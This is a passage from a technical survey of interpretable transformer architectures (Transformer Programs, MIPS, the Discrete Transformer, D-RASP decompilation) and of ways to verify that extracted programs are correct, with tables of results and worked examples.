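$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}.$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the starting temperature and $\tau_2$ is the final one, so $\alpha$ rises from zero to one. Training therefore moves from softmax, which gives every option a nonzero probability, to sparsemax, which can set some probabilities to zero.

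They also let a head mix its matching rule with a continuous score and gave the counting heads information about position. The table compares token accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Friedman and colleagues' result | Lai-Dang and colleagues' baseline | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 |
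| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 |
| Order by frequency | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 |

The large gain on double histogram depends on a weak baseline, since the original method had already reached 98.40%. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples per task where Friedman and colleagues used 16,000, which may explain part of the difference, but variation between random seeds may explain more. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that the share of fully correct answers on this task ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across seeds. Their implementation of the adaptive changes also scored below its comparison baseline.

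The program for ordering by frequency shrank from 1,334 lines to 894, and the one for classifying questions shrank from 5,520 to 827 but lost 0.6 points of accuracy. Mixing in a continuous score also makes a head harder to describe. The code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print for comparison includes the matching rules but omits the scores and the network that mixes them, so a builder should check that such code gives the same outputs as the trained model.

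### Symbolic regression and MIPS

Transformer Programs produce long lists of cases because their variables are categories. When the variables are numbers, a formula can replace the list. Ordinary regression fits the coefficients of a formula whose shape the researcher has fixed, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches for the shape, trying expressions built from operations such as addition and multiplication to find one that is both accurate and short. Some tools enumerate the expressions in order. Others, such as PySR, keep a population of candidates, alter and recombine them, and retain the best.

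Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used symbolic regression to extract programs from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state, a vector that serves as its memory. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), has four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly.
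2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form, and rounds those that are within 0.01 of an integer.
3. It looks for integers or bits in the hidden states. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2 and the network is in effect storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It tabulates how these integers change at each step, finds formulas for the table and puts them into a Python loop.

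For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS mapped to two bits. One bit is the current digit of the answer, and the other is the carry, which is 1 when at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. The resulting program uses the addition method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones far longer than those in training.

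MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when noise introduced a few wrong integers into the table, because no short formula fits a table with mistakes. It also failed when the network stored information in continuous quantities.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, combines the two approaches in the Discrete Transformer. The model has slots like a Transformer Program, but each slot holds a single ordinary number. Training pushes the model towards discrete choices, so no one has to look for integers afterwards.

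As before, each module appends its output to the stream:

$$h_{l+1} = [\,h_l \,;\, o_l\,].$$

A model with one input, one layer, two heads and two small MLPs therefore ends with five numbers at each position, V0 to V4. Each module reads from the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{read}}$, which has one row for each input the module needs and one column for each available variable. Training turns each row into a choice of one variable, using the same blend of softmax and sparsemax as Lai-Dang and colleagues.

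An attention head works as a pointer. It picks one variable as the query and one as the key, expands each number into a vector so that it can compare them, and adds a learned preference for certain distances between positions. Each position then selects one sender. The head has no value matrix, so it copies the sender's number unchanged. All arithmetic takes place in the small MLPs, or sub-MLPs, each of which reads just two numbers and outputs one:

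$$o = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2, \qquad u = (u_1, u_2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables in the stream.

The restriction to two inputs makes symbolic regression practical, because a function of two numbers is much easier to identify than a function of twenty. Zhang and colleagues also tried one, three and four inputs. With one input, a small model couldn't learn addition modulo 3. With four it could, but the extracted formula had about ten times the error it had with two.

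With two inputs, the error on the parity of the last three bits was 0.469, compared with almost zero for three. Zhang and colleagues explain that this task needs a genuine three-way interaction. But a two-layer model could compute the parity of two bits in the first layer and combine it with the third bit in the second. Training evidently did not find this solution, much as it did not find the short program for reversing a string.

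### From trained weights to a program

Zhang and colleagues infer an attention head's rule from the positions it selects on validation data, not from its weights. They test whether the head always looks back by the same number of positions, and whether it selects the largest or smallest number within a window of recent positions. If the selections match either pattern often enough, they replace the head with code for that pattern.

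PySR finds a formula for each sub-MLP from recorded pairs of its inputs and outputs. The conversion then builds the program backwards from the weighted sum at the end. It drops variables with very small weights and replaces each remaining variable with its formula or pointer. It repeats this for the variables in those definitions until only the original inputs remain.

The code is therefore a fitted description, whereas a Transformer Program's code is an exact translation. A fitted description can be wrong when two rules match the validation data equally well. For example, if every validation sequence were increasing, "take the largest of the last two numbers" and "take the current number" would describe a head equally well.

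Some heads match neither hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues found that these heads had no effect on the final program, because their outputs were negligible or no later module used them. They also showed how to add patterns. Adding a test for equal keys let the method recover a lookup task, and keeping soft attention for one task let it recover a running average. However, someone has to think of each new pattern first.

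### Parity, worked through

The task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Writing $x$ for the current bit and $y$ for the previous one, the extracted program amounts to this:

```
V0 = x
V1 = y      # head 0 looks back one position
V2 = y      # head 1 looks back one position
V3 = 3.57*(V1 - 0.41)*(V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
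```

Few people would recognise parity in these numbers. Multiplying out the fourth line gives

$$V3 \approx 3.57xy - 1.464x - 1.464y - 0.010 .$$

Multiplying this by −0.56 gives $-2.00xy + 0.820x + 0.820y + 0.006$. The output line then adds $0.17x$ and, from the two identical heads together, $0.17y$. The total is

$$0.990x + 0.990y - 2.00xy + 0.006 \;\approx\; x + y - 2xy .$$

The small discrepancies arise because the printed coefficients have only two decimals. All four possible inputs give the right answer:

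| x | y | x + y − 2xy | Output of the rounded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.014 |

This check covers every case, so the simplified formula is provably correct for bits. It doesn't compute parity in general, since with $x = 2$ and $y = 1$ it gives −1, although the sum, 3, is odd.

### Results and failures

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 tasks, 24 with whole-number outputs and five with continuous ones. Most came from the MIPS benchmark. They left out tasks whose rule PySR's standard operations can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the scores apply to tasks that suit the method. The table shows all four whole-number tasks on which the extracted code was less than perfect, and some of the successes.

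| Task | MIPS accuracy | Discrete Transformer accuracy | Typical error (RMSE) of its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00008 |
| Motion on a spring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00006 |
| Parity of the last two bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| Running sum modulo 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |
| Binary addition | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.149 |
| Balanced parentheses | failed | 0.98 | 0.145 |
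| Binary division by 3 (`div_3`) | failed | 0.67 | 0.469 |
| Motion in a magnetic field (`magnetic`) | failed | 0.02 | 10.6 |
| Exponential moving average | not applicable | not applicable | 0.0000004 |
| Height in free fall | not applicable | not applicable | 0.009 |

By this count, the Discrete Transformer solved 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks perfectly and MIPS solved 21. Two of those 21, the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, don't appear in Michaud and colleagues' list of 62 tasks. The Discrete Transformer's advantage is in the five continuous tasks, to which MIPS doesn't apply.

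The failures come from training, not extraction, since the code faithfully reproduces networks that hadn't learned the task. For `magnetic`, the code's squared error is 10.6² ≈ 112, and the network's training loss was also 112. For `div_3`, both are 0.22. The `div_3` network may have learned almost nothing, despite its accuracy of 0.67. If a third of the correct answers are 1 and the rest 0, a program that always outputs 1/3 has an accuracy of 0.67 and an error of 0.471.

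The model gets a perfect score on the parity of a whole sequence, although Hahn proved that hard attention can't compute parity at every length. It can do this because, for tasks that need a running total, it receives its earlier outputs and predicts the next one. The extracted program for a cumulative sum only adds the last total to the next input. Cumulative parity then needs only the two-bit formula above, applied once per step.

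### Choosing the size and the annealing speed

A builder who can guess the formula can work out how many heads and sub-MLPs the model needs. Each number that the formula takes from another position needs a head, and each non-linear step needs a sub-MLP. For example, the sum of the last two numbers needs one head and no sub-MLP, parity of two bits needs one of each, and the spring needs two heads. Single-layer models with fewer parts than this failed on all three random seeds, while those with at least this many succeeded on all three. A builder who can't guess the formula can start with the smallest model and add parts until the error drops to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues searched over models with one or two layers, with two or three heads and two or three sub-MLPs per layer.

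Larger models usually still solve the task, but the code gets longer. The program for summing two numbers grew from 22 lines with one head to 123 lines with four layers of eight heads and eight sub-MLPs. In two of the four-layer models, the average error also rose above 0.1.

Redundancy is easy to see in the code. Several heads may copy the same position, as in the parity program, and some sub-MLPs output a constant. A more confusing form splits one quantity between modules. In the program for a freely moving body, two sub-MLPs multiply the same variable by −0.26 and −0.21, two heads copy the results from two positions back, and the output adds up seven terms. Writing $y_t$ for the position of the body and $x_t$ for the force on it, and combining the terms, gives

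$$y_t = 1.5\,y_{t-1} - 0.5\,y_{t-3} + x_t + 0.5\,x_{t-1} .$$

This is equivalent to the usual law, $y_t = 2y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. Using the same law one step earlier to eliminate $y_{t-2}$ shows the equivalence. The program is correct, but a physicist would have to do this algebra to recognise it.

An L1 penalty on the output weights removes much of the redundancy. In models with four layers, four heads and four sub-MLPs, it shortened the program for the sum task from 78 lines to 22, for the parity task from 85 to 42, and for the spring task from 96 to 34. The errors stayed below 0.01.

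Larger models also need slower annealing, because training takes time to select among redundant parts. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 by a constant factor per step, so halfway through training the temperature is 1 and sparsemax makes up 91% of the blend. With the large model on the spring task, annealing over 25 epochs (passes through the training data) gave a loss of 0.0037, compared with about 0.000002 over 50 epochs and 0.0000004 over 100.

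To check whether annealing is working, a builder can compute the loss twice during training, once with the soft choices and once with each choice rounded to its most likely option. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the soft loss fell first, and the gap between the two losses closed slightly later, as the choices stopped changing. A low soft loss alone isn't enough reason to stop training. Lee and colleagues extracted a Transformer Program from an addition model at that stage, and its accuracy collapsed.

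### Forcing a different algorithm

Because each kind of module has a single job, removing one forces the model to solve the task in another way. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally copies the previous number and uses a sub-MLP:

$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y).$$

The second term adds the difference if $x$ is larger and nothing otherwise. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the sub-MLPs, the model could no longer compute this. Instead, a head learned to attend to the larger of the two numbers and copy it.

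They also changed the algorithm by hiding information. The usual spring program computes $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. With the last two outputs hidden, the model found

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1},$$

which follows from substituting the first formula into itself. A builder can use this to ask for a program that avoids a certain input or operation, and the training error will show whether the model found one.

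### The expressivity given up

Zhang and colleagues say they deliberately trade expressivity for interpretability. Each head copies one number and each sub-MLP combines two, so the model can combine information from many positions only layer by layer. They expect that tasks that involve combining many positions or tracking a changing state may need more layers for longer sequences.

Ignoring the information in a head's choice of sender, a sub-MLP in the first layer can depend on up to two input numbers, one in the second layer on four, and one in layer *L* on 2^*L*. By this rough count, computing the parity of ten bits in a single pass would take at least four layers, whereas an ordinary attention head can average all ten bits at once. All the experiments used small models, and Zhang and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

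For a task with a known algorithm, training may not be necessary. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write a small transformer's weights directly in code and revise them after each test. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on examples the agent hadn't seen. The agents mostly implemented textbook methods, and they did less well on tasks without a known algorithm. At recognising paraphrases, their models scored below a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

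## Checking whether the extracted code is correct

Extracted code can be readable and still give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine small tasks and looked for errors that ordinary test scores don't reveal. Seven of the tasks came from Friedman and colleagues. The other two, both forms of addition, came from *Learning Transformer Programs even better* (2024), a reproduction study by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. The same checks work for any learned program whose task has an exact definition.

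### Score whole answers

Friedman and colleagues report token accuracy, the share of output positions that are correct. Lee and colleagues also report sequence accuracy, the share of inputs for which every position is correct. The table gives both accuracies, in per cent, for the best of 240 models on each task. In "addition with hints", a letter before each digit marks its place.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
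|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Some of the difference comes from errors compounding across tokens. If a program gets each of seven tokens right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right only about 70% of the time.

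Filler tokens also raise token accuracy. In ranking and addition, the answer is often shorter than the input, and the scoring counts the filler in the remaining positions. For example, the frequency ranking of seven copies of 5 is a single 5 followed by six filler tokens, so a program that gets the 5 wrong can still score 86%.

The examples also need checking. Before training, Lee and colleagues corrected two mistakes in the addition data they had inherited. The data generator treated each multi-digit answer as one token and never made the second number longer than one digit.

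### Score the soft model, the hard model and the code

Lee and colleagues separately score the soft model from training, the hard model with every choice rounded, and the extracted Python.

In one addition run, the soft model got 90.50% of complete answers right at epoch 71, but the code extracted from that checkpoint got only 14.16% right. A component that has learned to work with a blend of inputs may fail when it receives just one of them. Training for the full 500 epochs let the model adapt to more discrete choices, but its final score was only 56.12%. The best final score in that study, 69.60%, came from a run that did not have the highest soft peak. The checkpoint with the best soft score may therefore not produce the most accurate code.

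The final score also varies with the random seed. On double histogram, all five runs with an improved training set passed 99.89% as soft models, but their final scores were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

Checking that each choice is nearly certain before rounding does not ensure that the rounded network will work well. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) studies networks in which each unit learns which logical operation to apply to two inputs, and proves that even an optimal soft network with nearly certain choices can become a poor network after rounding. Intuitively, small changes can add up. If rounding changes the outputs of 1,000 units by 0.01 each in the same direction, their sum changes by 10. In Gerlach's image-classification experiments, a unit's uncertainty was also a poor predictor of how much rounding that unit would change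 the error.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) nearly eliminates the accuracy gap in such networks by combining Gumbel noise with hard choices in the forward pass. Transformer Programs already train with Gumbel noise but use soft choices in the forward pass, so a builder could try switching to hard ones.

For a Transformer Program, the hard model and the Python code should always give the same outputs, so any difference points to a bug in the conversion. In the Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues, the code is only fitted to the model, so comparing their outputs on the same inputs is an essential part of the audit.

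### Search for an input that fails

A perfect score on a test sample leaves open whether the program fails on other inputs. Lee and colleagues look for such failures with Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. An SMT solver receives a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and tries either to find values that meet all of them or to prove that none exist. For histogram, the conditions are:

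1. The input has a given length and contains only permitted symbols.
2. The output is what the trained program computes from that input.
3. At least one output differs from the correct count.

If the solver returns an input, Lee and colleagues run the extracted Python on it and accept it as a counterexample only if the answer is wrong. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If the solver runs out of time or attempts, the result is inconclusive.

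If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program is correct for that length, provided that the conditions describe both the program and the task accurately. For frequency ranking, the conditions required all distinct values to appear in order of decreasing count. Any violation was a real error, but a program could have met the conditions and still put tied values in the wrong order. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, also notes that such a proof applies to a version of the model with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the model rounds its numbers.

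When there are few possible inputs, it is simpler to run the program on all of them. For histogram, with one to seven values drawn from six symbols, there are $6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^7 = 335{,}922$ possible inputs. Somani notes that running the program on every input is enough to compare answers on a finite list. A solver or another proof method is still useful for claims about continuous quantities, such as the claim that no small change to an internal vector would alter the answer.

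### A program that counts to seven and answers six

The best histogram program got every sampled test input right, but it fails on seven copies of 4. The answer should be 7 at every position, and the program returns 6. This is the code that counts, slightly shortened:

```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"

pattern = select(tokens, tokens, num_predicate_0_0)
outputs = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)
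```

At each position that holds a 4, the rule selects every position that holds a 4, and `aggregate_sum` adds 1 for each, giving the correct count of 7. But the final classifier can only output the column headings of a separate weights file, which are 1 to 6. The file has no column for 7 because no training example had 7 as an answer. A random string of seven values from six symbols has only a 1 in 46,656 chance of repeating a single value throughout.

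The missing column does not explain every error. Lee and colleagues ran another histogram model of the same size on all 335,922 inputs, and it failed on 42. These included all six inputs in which a value appears seven times. The other 36 were among the 216 inputs in which a value appears six times, even though 6 was one of the model's possible answers.

Random testing easily misses errors this rare. A sample of 2,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole domain has a 78% chance of containing none of the 42. A tester would need about 24,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

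To fix the program, Lee and colleagues built 45% of the training examples to have large counts. In 60% of these, all the values were the same, and in the others, one value filled at least half the positions. The new examples also gave the classifier a column for 7. They retrained the whole model with five seeds, and all five hard models were correct on all 335,922 inputs.

Even so, a retrained program does not simply output its count. For seven copies of 4, one of them computes these scores at the first position:

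| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s, which is 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of the counts at all seven positions, which is 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count alone points to the wrong answer, and the output is 7 only because another component adds up the counts. Exhaustive testing shows that this method works for every permitted input, but few readers would guess that from the code.

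A similar change to the training data made sorting worse. The best sorting program had a perfect test score but turned six 3s into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. With ordinary training data, the five sorting models failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Adding inputs with many repeated values raised the average to 48. After about 30 retraining runs with different mixtures of training data, only one model was correct on every input.

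### A correct count that leads to a wrong answer

In frequency ranking, the program must list each distinct value once, from most to least frequent, with ties in order of first appearance. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the right answer is [4, 3, 1], but the best baseline program returns [4, 4, 1].

One rule correctly counts four 4s in the input and gives that count to the first two output positions. For each possible answer, the classifier then multiplies the count by a learned weight and adds the product to that answer's score. At the second position, the weight is about −2.15 for 3, the right answer, and −0.36 for 4, so the count lowers the right answer's score much more.

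Lee and colleagues then trained another program on more examples, with more ties. It returns [4, 1, 1]. At the second position, where the right answer is 3, the same component correctly counts two 3s, but this count also works against the right answer. The table shows the scores at that position.

| Contribution | Baseline, answer 3 | Baseline, answer 4 | Retrained, answer 3 | Retrained, answer 1 |
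|---|---|---|---|---|
| The count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In the retrained program, answer 1 also beats answer 4 by only 0.005, so rounding the weights to two decimals could change the output.

Sequence accuracy on this task rose from 16.45% to 57.60% with the new training data. However, the second score comes from a soft model on a test set with more ties, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

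### Reading a line and understanding the program

Each of these counting rules is easy to read and gives the right count, so a reader who checked only the rules would find nothing wrong. The error arises in the classifier, which adds up real-valued contributions from the whole program. Whether a weight of −2.15 is harmful depends on the other contributions to the same score. The weights are also in a separate file, so line counts, such as the 300 lines for Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, don't include them.

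Both ranking programs have 96 attention heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code. A count can affect the final score both directly and through later components. The table lets readers subtract the direct contribution, but to see what the program would do without the count, they would also have to remove it from every later calculation.

Lee and colleagues explain why the programs get particular inputs wrong, but they did not recover either program's full ranking algorithm. Oosterlaar and colleagues had trouble following even the 300-line sorting program. Friedman and colleagues suggest interpreting the more complex programs one feature at a time rather than as a single algorithm. This approach can locate an error, as it did here, but it can't show there are no others.

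A correct program can be hard to read too. Lee and colleagues hand-wrote one for frequency ranking that has only two layers but relies on a lookup table whose size grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the input length and $V$ is the number of symbols. With a length of eight and six symbols, the table has about 262,000 entries. Lee and colleagues don't claim that this is the smallest solution.

Some of the training results also remain unexplained. Requesting 50,000 ordinary examples for frequency ranking instead of 20,000 lowered average token accuracy from 81.78% to 69.16%. For addition, sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 76.30%, but Lee and colleagues had changed the mix of number lengths, the number of examples and the model size, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped. The final addition program still gives 31 instead of 41 for 19 + 22.

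### Why the checks cover only short inputs

The solver took about 100 minutes to check a double-histogram program on inputs of six values. It had not finished checking inputs of seven values after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 of them and found no errors. Neither check covered inputs of eight values, though the training data included them.

Testing every possible input also soon becomes impractical. Friedman and colleagues' larger tests used up to 16 symbols and 16 positions, which allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ strings. At a million strings per second, testing them all would take more than 500,000 years.

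For language models, the list of checked inputs is tiny compared with what people might type. Somani verified a small circuit in a modified model of GPT-2's size on 1,280 listed prompts, but does not claim that the result holds for other prompts. An earlier circuit, selected using 768 prompts, failed on one of 512 new ones.

Some programs in C-RASP, the counting language of Yang and Chiang, can be proved correct for every input length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate C-RASP into a language for control software that has mature checking tools. No method can decide every case, but theirs often succeeds within minutes. When a program fails the check, the tool returns a counterexample, which they add to the examples that guide the search for a better program. For brackets of one type, the search took 21 rounds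 to find a program that the tool proved equivalent to a known correct one at every length. Jiang and colleagues search for the code directly instead of extracting it from a transformer, so their proofs don't apply to any trained network.

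## Recovering programs from ordinarily trained transformers

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer can be converted into code because their designers restricted what the networks could learn. In an ordinary transformer, every head uses soft attention and all components write into the same residual stream, so there are no separate variables to print as code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network on pairs of transformer weights and RASP programs, but all the weights came from the Tracr compiler rather than ordinary training.

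Huang and colleagues (2026) decompile small GPT-2-style models trained in the standard way. They rewrite the whole network as an exact but very long program, then delete and simplify whatever they can without changing the outputs much. In this section, an edge is a connection from one component of the network to another, such as from an attention head to an MLP.

### D-RASP

The programs are in a version of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), in which every variable holds a vector at each position. A program starts with two variables. `token` has a 1 in the entry for the current token and zeros elsewhere, and `pos` encodes the position in the same way. There are four main operations:

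- `select(q, k, op=A)` gives each receiver $i$ and sender $s$ the score $q_i^\top A\, k_s$. If both variables are `token`, $A$ is a table with a score for every pair of tokens.
- `aggregate(s, v)` averages the variable `v` over the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the selectors.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP.
- `project` turns a variable into a score for each possible next token. The program adds up these scores to make its prediction.

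Selectors in D-RASP hold these scores instead of the ones and zeros of the original RASP. `aggregate` adds its selectors together and turns the totals into weights with softmax, so D-RASP can express an ordinary attention head exactly. Huang and colleagues also prove that a restricted version of D-RASP, with rounding and without `pos`, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

### The layer-norm assumption

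The translation has to follow each contribution to the residual stream separately. Layer normalisation gets in the way, because it divides the stream by a number that depends on all the contributions together. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can take the place of this divisor:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\to\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta .$$

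Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma^2(x)$ is their variance, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. With $\gamma = \gamma' = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, layer normalisation turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), apart from a tiny correction for $\epsilon$. The linear version turns them into (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). Huang and colleagues assume that such differences barely affect the network's final outputs. In support, they cite experiments by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned trained language models to work without the changing divisor and lost little performance.

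### An exact translation

If the replacement changes nothing, the translation theorem guarantees a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs as the transformer. The proof shows how to calculate the program from the weights.

The simplest case is a model with one layer and one head. At the start, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and the matrices $E$ and $P$ hold the learned vectors for tokens and positions. With query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$, the head's score is

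$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\, (E t_s + P p_s) .$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select`. One of them is $t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s$. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, however wide the residual stream is, so a reader can look up which tokens attend to which. The head's output also splits, into an average of the senders' tokens and an average of their positions. The whole program, without its matrices, is:

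```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
logits1 = project(token)
logits2 = project(pos)
logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
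```

The program grows exponentially with depth because it needs a variable for every route that information can take through the network. Suppose each layer has four heads. Each head makes a new version of both starting variables, bringing the total to 10. Huang and colleagues also count a separate MLP function for each variable, which doubles the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies the total by ten again, so 2,000 variables enter the fourth layer. Each of that layer's four heads needs a `select` for every pair of variables, for a total of 16 million lines. The full program has 16,201,616 lines for four layers, compared with 56 for one.

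### Pruning and simplifying

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by pruning the network in large pieces first. Every edge gets a trainable gate. Closing it replaces the sender's output with a constant vector, which is the same for every input and position, so no information gets through. Training chooses constants that do as little damage as possible and minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of open gates}).$$

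The first term measures how much the pruned model's predictions differ from the original's. Training sometimes mixes the real output and the constant in random proportions to get gradients for the gates. It also fits the constants that replace the layer-norm divisors. Closing one gate between two heads removes every line of the program that depends on that connection.

Next, the method writes out the remaining routes individually and prunes those. It also tries to split each MLP into a sum of functions with one input each, $f(x, y) \approx f_1(x) + f_2(y)$, because these are easier to inspect. In the published programs, 88% of the MLP operations have a single input. Some tasks need a joint function. For example, to check that a string has an even number of a's, one model's MLP compares the current position with the start marker's position. A last round of pruning removes individual `select`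 lines.

The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with entries from a small library, such as "the sender's value equals the receiver's" or "the sender is one position back" for matrices, and "keep only the largest entry" for MLPs. It keeps a replacement only if the program still agrees with the model closely enough. The library covered 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps or sample inputs and outputs. The sorting program has only five lines, but one of them refers to a table with more than 22,000 entries.

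Huang and colleagues judge the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every scored position. They prune with many values of $\lambda$ and keep the shortest program that reaches 90%. Library replacements later lowered the match accuracy of two of the published programs to 80% and 86%.

### Copying a list, line by line

One model with two layers of one head each learned to copy a list of numbers in which none repeats. This is its program in simplified notation:

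```
1. back  = select senders one position back
2. prev  = aggregate(back, token)
3. match = select senders whose prev equals the current token
           (if the current token is a marker: whose prev is start)
4. found = aggregate(match, token)
5. vote  = project: favour the number in found, ignore markers
6. bias  = project: slightly favour the end marker
7. predict the token with the highest vote + bias
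```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the numbers 7, 4 and 9, and a separator. The model should then produce 7, 4, 9 and an end marker, one at a time:

| Position | Token | `prev` | Positions selected in line 3 | `found` | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| 1 | 7 | start | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
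| 3 | 9 | 4 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| 4 | separator | 9 | 0 and 1 | half start, half 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | separator | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 | separator | end |

Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at each position. The start marker has nothing before it, so it stores itself. At position 5, the current token is 7. Line 3 finds position 2, the earlier position that stores 7 as its previous token, and line 4 copies the 4 from there.

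The program uses the markers to begin and end its output. At the separator, line 3 selects the two positions that store the start marker. Line 5 ignores markers, so 7 scores highest. At position 7, the search leads to the separator, so no number scores high, and the small bias in line 6 is enough to produce the end marker.

The second head is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It uses the first head's record of what came before each position. Zhou and colleagues had suggested this mechanism for copying without repeats, and researchers have also found induction heads in real language models. The program also shows why repeats cause trouble. In the list 7, 4, 7, 9, line 3 would select both the 4 and the 9 after the first 7.

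### Which models decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Each formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as "no three zeros in a row", and the model has to predict which symbols may come next.

| Kind of task | Generalised and decompiled | Generalised but not decompiled | Neither |
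|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were copying with repeats, parity and binary addition. These results fit the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program can solve the task.

The largest reduction was on the task of finding the most frequent letter. The program of 16,201,616 lines shrank to three lines, as did the 56-line program for the smaller model. Both shortened programs average the tokens in the string and predict the letter with the largest share.

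Another short program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker appears exactly once, so its share equals that of a single token. The MLP allows another opening bracket if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the marker's share.

### What a failure to decompile shows

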